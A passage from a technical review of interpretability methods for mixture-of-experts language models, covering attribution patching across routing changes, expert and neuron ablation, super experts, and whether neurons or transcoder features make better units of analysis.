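| Jump where expert 3 replaces expert 2 | −2.24 |
| True change | −1.45 |

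Even an exact integral has the wrong sign in this example. The example exaggerates the problem because it runs only two experts, with opposite outputs. With eight experts, the jump in any one layer is usually smaller, but a patch can cause jumps in every later layer, at every later position.

No published study seems to have measured the error of attribution patching on an MoE language model. The closest measurement is in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026), which tested Integrated Gradients on OLMoE. This method attributes an output to the input tokens by averaging gradients along a straight path from all-zero embeddings to the real ones. For a smooth model, the attributions should add up to the total change in the output, so any discrepancy is an error. Nguyen measured this error on 60 questions, once with the routers choosing experts at every step of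 the path and once with the experts fixed to those chosen for the real prompt. The table gives the median error as a share of the total change.

| Steps along the path | Experts chosen anew | Experts held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

With free selection, the error also did not fall steadily as the number of steps increased. It was 56% at 20 steps and higher at 50. At 200 steps, holding the expert selection fixed while letting the gate weights vary reduced the error on 57 of the 60 questions. Nguyen saw a similar pattern in small trials on Mixtral and Qwen1.5-MoE.

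These percentages probably overstate the problem for patching, because a path from empty embeddings is likely to cross many more routing boundaries than a path between two similar prompts. The attributions also remained useful for ranking tokens. When Nguyen deleted tokens in order of attribution, that order did better than random orders for 91% of the predicted tokens.

Developers of MoE models face the same gap in the gradient, because a router that never receives gradient from unselected experts learns little about them. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describes one solution, which is to compute gradients as if the selection step passed every expert's weight through unchanged. An experimenter could use this to score unselected experts, but would then have to run every expert, which is 16 times as many as usual in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The scores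 would also describe a model that blends all its experts, not the model under study.

*ReMoE* (2024) removes the jump by changing the architecture. Its router runs every expert whose score is above zero and uses the score as the gate weight, so an expert's influence grows smoothly from zero. Averaged gradients should work on such a model, though a gradient at a single point would still miss an expert that switches on later along the path. None of the models in the earlier tables uses this design.

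For ordinary top-k models, holding the experts fixed makes the gradient estimate more accurate, but the estimate then approximates the effect of a patch under fixed routing rather than the effect under free routing. An experimenter can use the estimate to shortlist components, then patch those exactly under free routing and count how many experts each patch replaced.

### Tracing a routing decision to earlier components

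When a patch does change which experts run, the next question is what the later routers responded to. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, answer it by splitting each router logit into contributions from everything upstream. If c is one of the terms that add up to the residual stream x before the router, its contribution to expert n's logit is

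s_n(c) = r_n · (γ ⊙ c) / RMS(x)

where r_n is the router's row for expert n, γ is the normalisation layer's learned scale, ⊙ is multiplication entry by entry, and RMS(x) is the root mean square of the full stream. Every term is divided by the same number, so the contributions add up to the real logit. The split can go further, from attention layers to single heads and the tokens they attend to, and from MoE layers to single experts.

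Li and colleagues measure a component's influence on a routing decision by the variance of its contributions across the experts. If a component adds 3 to every expert's logit, the variance is zero and the ranking doesn't change.

They applied the method to short web texts in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral. The token's own embedding strongly influenced the routers in the first layers, but this influence faded quickly. In later layers, MoE outputs usually influenced the routers more than attention outputs did. In OLMoE, this was true of every router above the first four layers.

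A few experts had unusually lasting influence on routing. In OLMoE, expert 9 in layer 1 and expert 14 in layer 4 strongly affected routers many layers later, and the influence of expert 30 in layer 2 kept growing up to the last layer. In Qwen3, expert 92 in layer 2 had the greatest influence on nearly all later layers, while expert 68 in layer 1 mainly affected the next layer. Some of these are "super experts", which earlier researchers identified by their extremely large outputs. But large outputs don't guarantee influence on routing. One super expert in DeepSeek-V2-Lite ranked 55th for influence among the 64 experts in its layer. DeepSeek and Mixtral also had layers that stood out from their neighbours, but their influence didn't always persist in the same way.

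Patching an early expert of this kind could reroute a token through most of the model. To test whether the influence was causal, Li and colleagues set the output of OLMoE's expert 9 in layer 1 to zero. This eliminated the lasting influence of both layer 1 and layer 4. Removing expert 14 in layer 4 left only a faint trace of layer 1's influence. They concluded that expert 9 activates expert 14 and that the two then act together on later routers. Removing an otherwise similar expert in layer 1 had no such effect.

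The method also connects routing to known attention circuits. On the task with John and Mary, the heads in OLMoE that copy the right name to the output affected the last layer's router more than heads with no clear role in the task did. Patching such a head could therefore change the answer directly and by changing which experts run.

Li and colleagues checked their variance measure by deleting each layer-1 expert's contribution from later router logits and recording how far the top experts moved in the ranking. These shifts had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.71 with variance. This is a weak test, because both quantities come from the same split of the logits and the model didn't recompute anything after each deletion.

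Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, ran a stronger test. They built small MoE models from the dense models SmolLM2-135M and Gemma-3-270M, with 16 routed experts per layer, two of which run. They intervened on earlier components, let the rest of the model recompute, including its choice of experts, and measured the change in the gap between the logits of the lowest-ranked selected expert and the highest-ranked excluded expert. They then checked how well several scores from the unedited run predicted these changes. The gradient score in the table is the component times the gradient of the gap, which is attribution patching towards zero. In each cell, the first figure is for SmolLM2 and the second is for Gemma.

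| Score | Rank correlation with true effects | Largest effect identified |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the component's vector | 0.66 / 0.60 | 32% / 26% |
| Li and colleagues' variance | 0.65 / 0.67 | 9% / 38% |
| Li and colleagues' split, applied to the gap | 0.57 / 0.62 | 21% / 39% |
| Gradient | 0.72 / 0.78 | 33% / 52% |

In the SmolLM2 models, the variance score predicted the effects no better than the length of the vector, which doesn't depend on the router. The contributions account exactly for the logits in the run that produced them, but they leave out how later layers respond when a component changes. The gradient includes part of that response and did best in both families, although it misses changes in which experts are selected along the way. It identified the most influential component only a third to a half of the time, so a shortlist for exact patching should include more than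 the top candidate.

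## Finding which experts and neurons matter

OLMoE has 1,024 experts and about a million neurons, too many to remove one by one on more than a few prompts. Researchers therefore rank components by a score that takes less compute to calculate, then test only the highest-ranked ones. The ranking is useful only if it predicts the effect of removing a component.

### Knowledge neurons in a dense model

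The best-known ranking of neurons comes from *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), in which Dai, Dong and colleagues looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT-base. This dense model fills in blanks instead of continuing a text, and has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each.

Take the prompt "The capital of Ireland is ___". Let P(a) be the probability of "Dublin" when the experimenter sets one neuron's activation to a, and let ā be that neuron's activation in an ordinary run. The neuron's score is

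score = ā ∫₀¹ P′(αā) dα

where P′ is the derivative of P. This is Integrated Gradients applied to one neuron instead of to the input tokens, and Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps. An exact integral would equal P(ā) − P(0), the drop in probability from setting the neuron to zero. The score is therefore an estimate of a single-neuron ablation.

A high-scoring neuron may respond to the wording of a prompt rather than to the fact. Dai and colleagues scored neurons for each fact on about nine differently worded prompts, selected those that reached a fifth of the top score, and kept only the ones that recurred in most of the wordings. They adjusted the required share of wordings until the average was between two and five neurons per fact, so the small number is partly a result of that adjustment. The table compares these neurons with ones chosen by the same procedure from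 activation size alone.

| | Chosen by score | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Overlap between two facts of the same kind | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Overlap between two facts of different kinds | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the answer's probability after zeroing them | −29.0% | −1.5% |
| Change after doubling them | +31.2% | −1.3% |

Zeroing the neurons is nearly the same test as the one that selected them, so doubling them gives better evidence. Dai and colleagues also measured the neurons' activation on sentences from the web. It averaged 0.485 when a sentence contained both the subject and the object of the fact, and 0.019 when it contained only the subject.

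A relative fall of 29% would take a probability from 60% to 43%, which often leaves the same answer in first place. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, found this weakness when they applied the method to grammar. In BERT, the method identified one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those", and grammar was about as localised as facts. But editing the neurons reversed the model's choice between a right and a wrong form in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, they cite an evaluation in which such edits produced the intended answer in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Zeroing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which often precedes plural nouns but isn't itself plural. Niu and colleagues conclude that these neurons hold patterns of word use rather than knowledge.

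Which neurons are found also depends on how the question is worded. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, compared the sets of neurons found for different wordings of the same fact. In LLaMA3-8B, 77% of facts had inconsistent sets under all three localisation methods, although that share depends on the threshold the researchers chose. For these facts, erasing the neurons found with one wording hardly affected the model's responses to the other wordings (a score of 0.04, against 0.30 for consistent facts). Erasing the neurons for all wordings had a larger effect, but it roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text.

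### Scoring neurons inside experts

In an MoE model, the same neuron can matter more or less depending on its expert's gate weight, and it contributes nothing when the router skips the expert. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, build this into a score that requires no gradients. Let u be the residual stream just before the MoE layer's update, v the neuron's output (its activation times its output vector) and g the gate weight. The neuron's importance for the right token t is

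I = log p(t | u + gv) − log p(t | u)

where p comes from applying the unembedding directly to the stream. Suppose u gives the right token a probability of 1%, and v alone would add 2 to its logit. Ignoring normalisation, the score is 0.79 at a gate weight of 0.4 and 0.10 at a gate weight of 0.05. Leaving out the gate weight would give 1.94 for both. Since no later layer runs, the score covers only the neuron's direct effect on the output.

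Li and colleagues used this method on 12 kinds of relation, such as countries and their capitals, in three MoE and three dense models. They defined layer efficiency as the sum of the gains from the feed-forward layers divided by the number of layers.

| Model | Layers | Total gain | Gain per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B (dense) | 32 | 5.16 | 0.161 |
| Qwen1.5-7B (dense) | 32 | 6.49 | 0.203 |
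| Mistral-7B (dense) | 32 | 6.74 | 0.211 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 24 | 7.36 | 0.307 |
| OLMoE | 16 | 4.98 | 0.311 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 6.79 | 0.212 |

The abstract of the latest version gives the MoE models' advantage as 31%. An earlier version gave 37%, which still appears in the introduction. The 31% matches a comparison of the three MoE models' average with the figure for Mistral, the best dense model. Compared with the dense models' average, the advantage would be 44%.

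Most of this advantage comes from dividing by the number of layers. OLMoE has the highest gain per layer but the lowest total gain. Qwen1.5-MoE's total gain is only 13% higher than Qwen1.5-7B's. Mixtral and Mistral have the same number of layers and almost identical results. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that routing itself makes layers more efficient.

To test the attribution, Li and colleagues found the 100 most important neurons for each relation, ranked the routed experts by how many of these neurons they contained, and blocked the top experts. They measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The table shows this score before and after blocking ten experts.

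| Relation | Qwen1.5-MoE | OLMoE | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and capital | 0.71 → 0.40 | 1.00 → 0.76 | 1.00 → 0.93 |
| Country and language | 0.94 → 0.92 | 0.96 → 0.68 | 0.98 → 0.97 |
| Name and birthplace | 0.85 → 0.81 | 0.82 → 0.60 | 0.87 → 0.87 |
| Fruit and inside colour | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.76 → 0.41 | 0.74 → 0.56 |
| Occupation and age | 0.22 → 0.36 | 0.36 → 0.40 | 0.35 → 0.58 |

OLMoE's score on capitals fell to 0.76, a drop of 24%, not the 76% drop on geography reported in the abstract. OLMoE lost less than Qwen1.5-MoE on that relation but more on most of the others. Blocking only the top expert usually lowered either model's score by less than 0.05. The published tables include no run with ten random experts blocked, so we can't tell from them how much of the drop was specific to the chosen experts.

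In Qwen1.5-MoE, about 75 of the 100 top neurons were in the shared expert, which supplies half of the feed-forward neurons that run on any one token. But with only the shared expert running, the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens in just 3% of cases. This fell to 0% with only the top routed expert and rose to 82% with both, close to the full model's 85%.

### Attribution during training

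To find out when neurons become important during training, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, applied the gated score to saved checkpoints of OLMoE and of OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same laboratory. They compared the top 1% of neurons at each checkpoint with the top 1% at the next, dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either set.

In OLMoE, the overlap for feed-forward neurons rose to 27% after 70,000 training steps, fell to 17% at 200,000 and reached 44% when training ended at 1.2 million. In OLMo, it peaked at 10% and had fallen to 5% when training ended at 600,000 steps. OLMoE's pattern of importance across layers settled early. Between 10,000 and 600,000 steps, its average correlation between checkpoints was 0.97, compared with 0.54 for OLMo.

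Wang and colleagues then masked the most important components and measured the relative drop in how often the right answer was among the top ten.

| Masked components | OLMoE | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Top attention head | 0.06% | 16.5% |
| Top ten attention heads | 9.4% | 50.4% |
| Top 1% of feed-forward neurons | 35.5% | 96.2% |

Wang and colleagues infer that sparsity makes a model store knowledge in a more distributed way. The result for attention heads is striking because ten heads are 4% of OLMoE's total and only 1% of OLMo's. The result for neurons is harder to compare because masking a neuron in OLMoE has no effect on tokens that its expert doesn't receive, so the mask may remove fewer active neurons than in OLMo. The models also differ in depth, number of active parameters and, as they acknowledge, training data. Comparing one pair of models can't separate the effects of these differences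 from the effect of routing.

### Whether routing statistics predict importance

Some ways of ranking whole experts take even less compute. Developers who prune MoE models often remove the experts that the router selects least or that have the smallest activations. Engmann and colleagues tested whether such statistics predict the effect of removing an expert on a single token. They tested four statistics in five layers each of OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for a total of 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model. The statistics were how often the router selects the expert, its average gate weight when selected, the size of its activations, and how much its activations vary.

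For each combination, they sampled 200 token positions from Wikipedia text. At each position, they ranked the running routed experts by the statistic, then measured the change in loss on the next token when they removed the highest-ranked expert and, separately, the lowest-ranked one. They removed an expert by setting its output to zero and left any shared experts alone. If the statistic is a valid guide, removing the highest-ranked expert should raise the loss more on average.

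They expressed the result as Cohen's d, the average difference between the two loss changes divided by the standard deviation of that difference. The table gives the range across the five layers.

| Ranking | OLMoE | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection frequency | −0.07 to +0.07 | −0.13 to +0.11 | −0.04 to +0.16 |
| Average gate weight | −0.10 to +0.07 | −0.01 to +0.13 | −0.07 to +0.10 |
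| Activation size | −0.10 to +0.14 | +0.02 to +0.11 | +0.01 to +0.16 |
| Activation variability | −0.10 to +0.14 | +0.05 to +0.22 | +0.04 to +0.10 |
| Gate weight on this token | −0.11 to +0.23 | −0.03 to +0.12 | +0.07 to +0.10 |

None of the 60 combinations passed both required tests, a t-test with a threshold corrected for multiple tests and a rank-based test. One combination, activation variability in Qwen1.5-MoE's last layer (d = 0.222), passed the t-test but failed the rank-based test.

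The last row of the table is a control that ranks experts by their gate weight on the token itself, which a developer can't know before running the model. This ranking predicted the effect only in OLMoE's last layer, with d = 0.231 and a 95% confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.37. If the differences followed a normal distribution, the expert with the larger gate weight would matter more on about 59% of tokens. Engmann and colleagues take this result as evidence that their test could have detected a useful statistic.

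The contrast between the control and the statistics is smaller than it sounds. The control's rank-based p-value was 0.019, above its corrected threshold of 0.01, so it would also fail under the stricter rule. The statistics also weren't pure noise. In Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, activation size and variability had a positive d in all 20 combinations, averaging about 0.08, but 200 tokens per combination were too few to confirm effects that small. The audit is good evidence that these statistics are poor guides to single tokens, but it doesn't show that they contain no information.

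In Qwen1.5-MoE, removing experts with larger gate weights tended to change the residual stream more, with rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.74. But the size of that change was only weakly correlated with the effect on the logits, at 0.08 in the first layer and 0.28 to 0.39 in the others.

In Qwen1.5-MoE, statistics that fail on single tokens also seem to fail for pruning, which removes an expert on every token. *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* (2026) reports that when experts were removed one at a time, the rise in loss had no meaningful relation to router probability, token counts, or weight, activation and gradient statistics. Some frequently selected experts even seemed to be harmful.

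### What redundancy does to single-expert ablation

Engmann and colleagues also removed several experts at once from OLMoE. At 500 token positions, they removed the k running experts with the highest gate weights in one layer. The table gives the average rise in loss, in nats. A rise of 0.1 nats lowers the probability of the right token by about 10%.

| Layer | 1 of 8 experts removed | 2 removed | 4 removed | 7 removed |
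|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| 15 | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.290 | 0.431 |

In the tested layers from 0 to 9, removing seven of the eight experts raised the loss by at most 0.083. Engmann and colleagues argue that this is why so many pruning criteria seem to work, since almost any choice of expert in such layers is nearly harmless.

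These removals affected one layer at one position, and everything else ran as usual, so they don't show that OLMoE could do without most of its experts. When Li and colleagues limited OLMoE to one expert per token, the right answer was among the top ten tokens in less than 20% of cases, compared with 81% with three experts and 83% with four.

Removing a single expert could be harmless because it adds little to what the residual stream already contains, because other experts write much the same thing, or because later layers compensate, as in the self-repair seen in dense models. OLMoE's last layer is more sensitive to removal, possibly because no later layers can compensate, or because removing an expert there moved the stream 41 times as far as in layer 0. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the displacement grew almost as much with depth, but the gate weight didn't predict the effect of removal in the last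 layer.

If two experts are interchangeable, removing either one alone has no effect. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes a way to find such pairs among neurons in dense models. The method zeroes each knowledge neuron separately, then zeroes pairs of those whose removal hardly lowered the answer's probability. If zeroing a pair does lower the probability, the paper calls the two neurons "degenerate", meaning that they store the same knowledge. Testing every pair is feasible for the eight experts running on one token, which form 28 pairs, but OLMoE's 1,024 experts form more than 500,000.

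Removing a redundant expert may not reveal what it does, so another test is to add it where the router might not have chosen it. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) forced Qwen3-30B-A3B to use experts that religious words often activate, one in each of 16 middle layers. At a nominal gate weight of 0.42, typical for a top-ranked expert, religious words became 3.45 times as likely, while forcing random experts didn't make them more likely. At a weight of 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared.

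Some researchers deliberately measure only the part of an expert's contribution that the other experts can't replace. *Awakening Dormant Experts* (2026) scores an expert by removing it, renormalising the remaining gate weights and averaging the rise in loss over difficult tokens.

### Experts whose removal breaks the model

A few experts cannot be replaced by others. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for experts in the early layers whose largest output values were far above those of other experts. They compared removing these "super experts" with removing the same number of random experts, using scores averaged over several benchmarks.

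| Model | Experts removed | Full model | Super experts removed | Random experts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 60.3 | 43.9 | 60.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 |

Removing these three of Qwen3's 6,144 experts made the model write repetitive, uninformative text. Su and colleagues trace the damage to attention. The super experts create extremely large values in the residual stream at a few tokens, often including the first, and attention heads attend heavily to those tokens regardless of content. This attention pattern collapses when the super experts are removed.

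An activation statistic can identify critical experts if it measures extreme values rather than the average. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, these experts are in layers 3 and 4. Engmann and colleagues would have missed them because their audit tested only layers 1, 7, 13, 20 and 26.

Super experts can also mislead anyone looking for the experts behind a particular skill. Removing one from Qwen3 would hurt arithmetic, but it would hurt almost everything else too. An experimenter who finds a large effect from removing an expert should test the model on unrelated tasks before attributing a skill to that expert.

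### Knockouts in a small model

Single experts had large effects in the small models that Ternovtsii and Bilak trained for *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*. The models have 76 to 84 million parameters and eight layers of 1,024 experts. Each expert has one neuron, so removing an expert is closer to ablating a neuron than to removing one of OLMoE's experts, which have 1,024 neurons each.

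For each prompt, Ternovtsii and Bilak found the expert with the highest gate weight in a layer and set that expert's weights to zero. After "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", removing one expert in layer 6 cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. The KL divergence from the original prediction was 0.468, the largest in this experiment. The mean divergence over prompts was 0.232 in layer 0 and 0.162 in layer 6.

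A second experiment blocked individual experts already linked to a category of words, so that the router could not choose them. Blocking one expert lowered the probability of words about time by 34%, and blocking another lowered the probability of place names by 23%. Blocking the experts for numbers and for connectives such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely chose them on the test prompts. Blocking random experts had no effect either, but that comparison is uninformative because, with 1,024 experts per layer, a random one almost never runs on a given prompt. Blocking a different expert that was running would have been a better control.

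Experts as a group matter in these models too. When Ternovtsii and Bilak zeroed all of them in the companion paper, *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), perplexity rose from 33.9 to 494.5. A single expert seems to matter much less in OLMoE than in the small model. Removing the top expert in layer 0 had an effect of 0.232 nats in the small model and 0.009 nats in OLMoE. The two studies' figures are roughly comparable because KL divergence equals the expected rise in loss if the original predictions were correct.

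Ternovtsii and Bilak don't claim that their results extend to larger models or to experts with many neurons. The prompts may also explain part of the gap. Ternovtsii and Bilak wrote short prompts with a clear theme, while Engmann and colleagues sampled positions from running text, where most tokens barely depend on any one layer. Even with seven of eight experts removed from OLMoE's last layer, the median rise in loss was below 0.02 nats, but the loss rose by at least 2.6 nats on one token in 20. An average over random tokens can make an expert look dispensable even when a few predictions depend heavily on it.

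## Interpreting single neurons, experts and expert paths

Ablation and attribution can show that a component affects the output, but the experimenter still has to work out what it does. The obvious way is to collect the texts on which it is most active and describe what they have in common. This is difficult for a polysemantic neuron, and for several years many researchers instead studied units extracted with a second trained model. In 2026 several groups argued for going back to neurons. In MoE models, researchers could also choose an expert or a whole expert path as the unit to describe.

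### Superposition and learned dictionaries

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A layer can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept has its own direction and the directions overlap.

Suppose two neurons represent three concepts with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Later layers detect a concept by taking the dot product of the neurons' activations with its direction and ignoring negative results. If only the first concept is present, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so later layers correctly detect only that concept. If the first two occur together, their vectors add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each concept reads as 0.5 instead of 1. This works well, therefore, for concepts that rarely occur together. But neither neuron has a single meaning. The second, for example, is positive for the second concept and negative for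 the third.

Early attempts to describe neurons in language models went badly. Cammarata recalls two from 2023 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In Anthropic's study of a small one-layer model, the rater could form no hypothesis about the median neuron. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE takes an activation vector x and computes a longer vector z, most of whose entries are zero:

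z = TopK(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

TopK keeps the few largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offsets b and c to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. In the example above, a three-feature SAE could give each concept its own feature.

A transcoder has the same form, but it takes a feed-forward layer's input and predicts the layer's output. Researchers can therefore replace the layer with a transcoder when they trace how features in one layer affect those in the next. Both tools must be trained separately for every layer, and their features describe an approximation of the model.

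### The case for returning to neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) asked what transcoders find that the neurons don't already provide. They counted each neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative, because the two signs occur on different inputs and push the residual stream in opposite directions. In the earlier notation, with weight vectors u and v, strong positive activations come mainly from inputs along v + u and strong negative ones from inputs along v − u. They kept only the strongest units in each layer, usually 32 to 128.

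A transcoder feature is called a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both closely match those of one neuron. Two-thirds of the way through four Gemma 3 models, such features made up 6 to 37% of the dictionary but 58 to 83% of all feature activations. Their share of activations is lower elsewhere. Averaged over the second half of each model, with a stricter threshold, it was 14 to 59% in the 13 transcoders examined.

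The other features seemed less dependable. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the same transcoder from two random starting points, only about 20,000 of some 260,000 features had a close match in the other run, and 62% of those were neuron features. They also compared the transcoder's Jacobian, the matrix of how each output responds to each input, with the real layer's. The cosine similarity was about 0.3 for both the full transcoder and its neuron features alone, and 0.05 for the other features.

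On 113 classification tasks, the best single neuron had a higher average AUC than the best single transcoder feature in all eight models, by 0.011 to 0.071 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). In another test, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons and trained a linear map in each layer to correct the output. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original ones than transcoders did, although transcoders reproduced the layer outputs more accurately.

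Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a similar case in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each forward pass raised their model's loss by 2.9%. If the loss were 2 nats, it would rise by 0.058 nats and perplexity would rise by about 6%. They then traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones it affects, and grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect.

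AI agents wrote a description of each neuron by running experiments on it. A judge model given only the description could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Activations simulated from the descriptions undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. Texts written from the descriptions alone activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

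Cammarata, also at Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known examples of neurons that seem to mix meanings. In the image model InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Changing the architecture, while keeping the size and training data the same, made 99 to 100% of them easy to interpret. For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons, counting each sign separately, have one main function, 7% have two related ones, and researchers don't yet understand 2 to 4%. In Cammarata's view, many apparent mixtures are extensions of an original meaning. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself".

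The strongest evidence does not all come from the same kind of model:

| Source | Model | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Shabalin and Piotrowski, main results | Gemma 2 and 3, Qwen3, Llama 3 (1 to 27 billion parameters) | Dense |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski, supplementary tests | Gemma 4 26B-A4B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Qwen3-Coder-Next | MoE |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | MoE |
| Cammarata, the 90% estimate | Qwen3-32B | Dense |

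Cammarata reports similar results for models as large as Kimi K3, but leaves the details to a companion paper.

### What strong activations leave out

The evidence in all three works comes mainly from strong activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a judge model ten texts for each of two units and asked which unit another text belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the texts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. The 95% accuracy that Tigges and colleagues report was measured against random text, which a description of the general topic might rule out. Texts that nearly activate the neuron would be a harder test.

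Transcoder features are clearly better than neurons at detecting some rare, specific patterns. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched Gemma 3 4B's early layers for the best detector of each of 1,500 word pairs such as "social security". The text that most activated the best transcoder feature contained the pair in 75.6% of cases, compared with 0.0% for the best neuron. They also found what looks like superposition. When Gemma translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active: one for "red" and "transparent", one for colour words in general, and one for similar-sounding words such as "teddy". One of their transcoders had features that responded only to "red", and two of these were roughly weighted sums of a few neurons.

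How unstable non-neuron features are also depends on how the transcoder was trained. With JumpReLU, which gives each feature a learned threshold instead of keeping a fixed number of features active, about 67,000 features recurred between runs and only about 13,000 matched neurons, so most of the recurring features must represent something other than a single neuron.

Neurons are a sensible place for an experimenter to start, since they need no training and ablating them acts on the model itself. They are also becoming easier to look up. *The Residual Stream* (2026), the blog of Neuronpedia, a site for browsing model features, lists a November release of 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

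### Whether expert neurons are less polysemantic

Herbst and colleagues compared neurons in six MoE and six dense models using k-sparse probing, a method from Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues. The probe is a linear classifier that uses only k neurons to predict whether a token belongs to a concept. If one neuron is enough, the layer has a neuron that at least separates the concept from the other tokens in the test, and may be devoted to it.

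They used 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 LaTeX elements such as superscripts, 20 code elements such as loops, and 10 text properties such as capital letters. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them positive. They chose the k neurons whose average activation differed most between positive and negative tokens and trained the probe on 75% of the data. They then computed its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on the other 25%. They did this for every layer of the dense models and every expert of the MoE models, and reported the best result for each concept.

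With k = 1, the MoE models often came close to their best possible score, while the dense models did poorly. The gap narrowed as k grew. OLMoE also scored higher than OLMo-7B, a dense model with about the same total number of parameters but seven times as many active ones. MoE models with sparser routing scored higher. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts, scored lowest among them.

Two features of this design could favour MoE models. The first is that Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens the router had sent to it, so the router had already acted as a coarse filter, as they point out. A neuron that would respond to both legal terms and brackets looks monosemantic if its expert never receives brackets. Testing this way is reasonable for studying what the neuron does in the running model, but the dense neurons had to separate the concept from a full range of tokens.

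The filter can also leave positive and negative tokens unbalanced. If a share p of the tokens is positive, a probe that labels every token positive has an F1 score of 2p/(1 + p). This is 0.67 for a balanced set and 0.97 if 95% of an expert's tokens are positive. An expert that receives mostly LaTeX could therefore score highly on a LaTeX concept even if its neurons were uninformative. Herbst and colleagues don't describe rebalancing the data after filtering it.

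The second is the search for the best expert. The table gives the number of candidates for each concept and the average number of test tokens per candidate, assuming the router spreads tokens evenly.

| Model | Candidates | Test tokens per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | 32 | 1,250 |
| Qwen3-4B (dense) | 36 | 1,250 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 256 | 313 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1,024 | 156 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 78 |

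Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result unless the winner is tested again on new tokens, and Herbst and colleagues describe no such test. If every candidate classified 80% of tokens correctly, with independent errors, the best layer of Qwen3-4B would score about 82% by chance and the best expert of Qwen3-30B-A3B about 95%. Real candidates differ in quality and their errors are related, so the actual inflation is probably smaller. But it would still grow as routing becomes sparser, and Herbst and colleagues attribute that same trend in their scores to sparsity itself.

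MoE models also have more neurons to choose from. OLMoE has about a million and OLMo-7B about 350,000, so matching their parameter counts doesn't match the number of candidate neurons. But neuron count can't be the whole explanation, since Mixtral has more than three times as many neurons as OLMoE and scored lower.

A stricter test would evaluate the dense model's neurons on the same filtered tokens, choose the best expert on one set of tokens and score it on another, and use a measure unaffected by class balance. The finding is plausible, but its size will remain uncertain until someone runs such a test.

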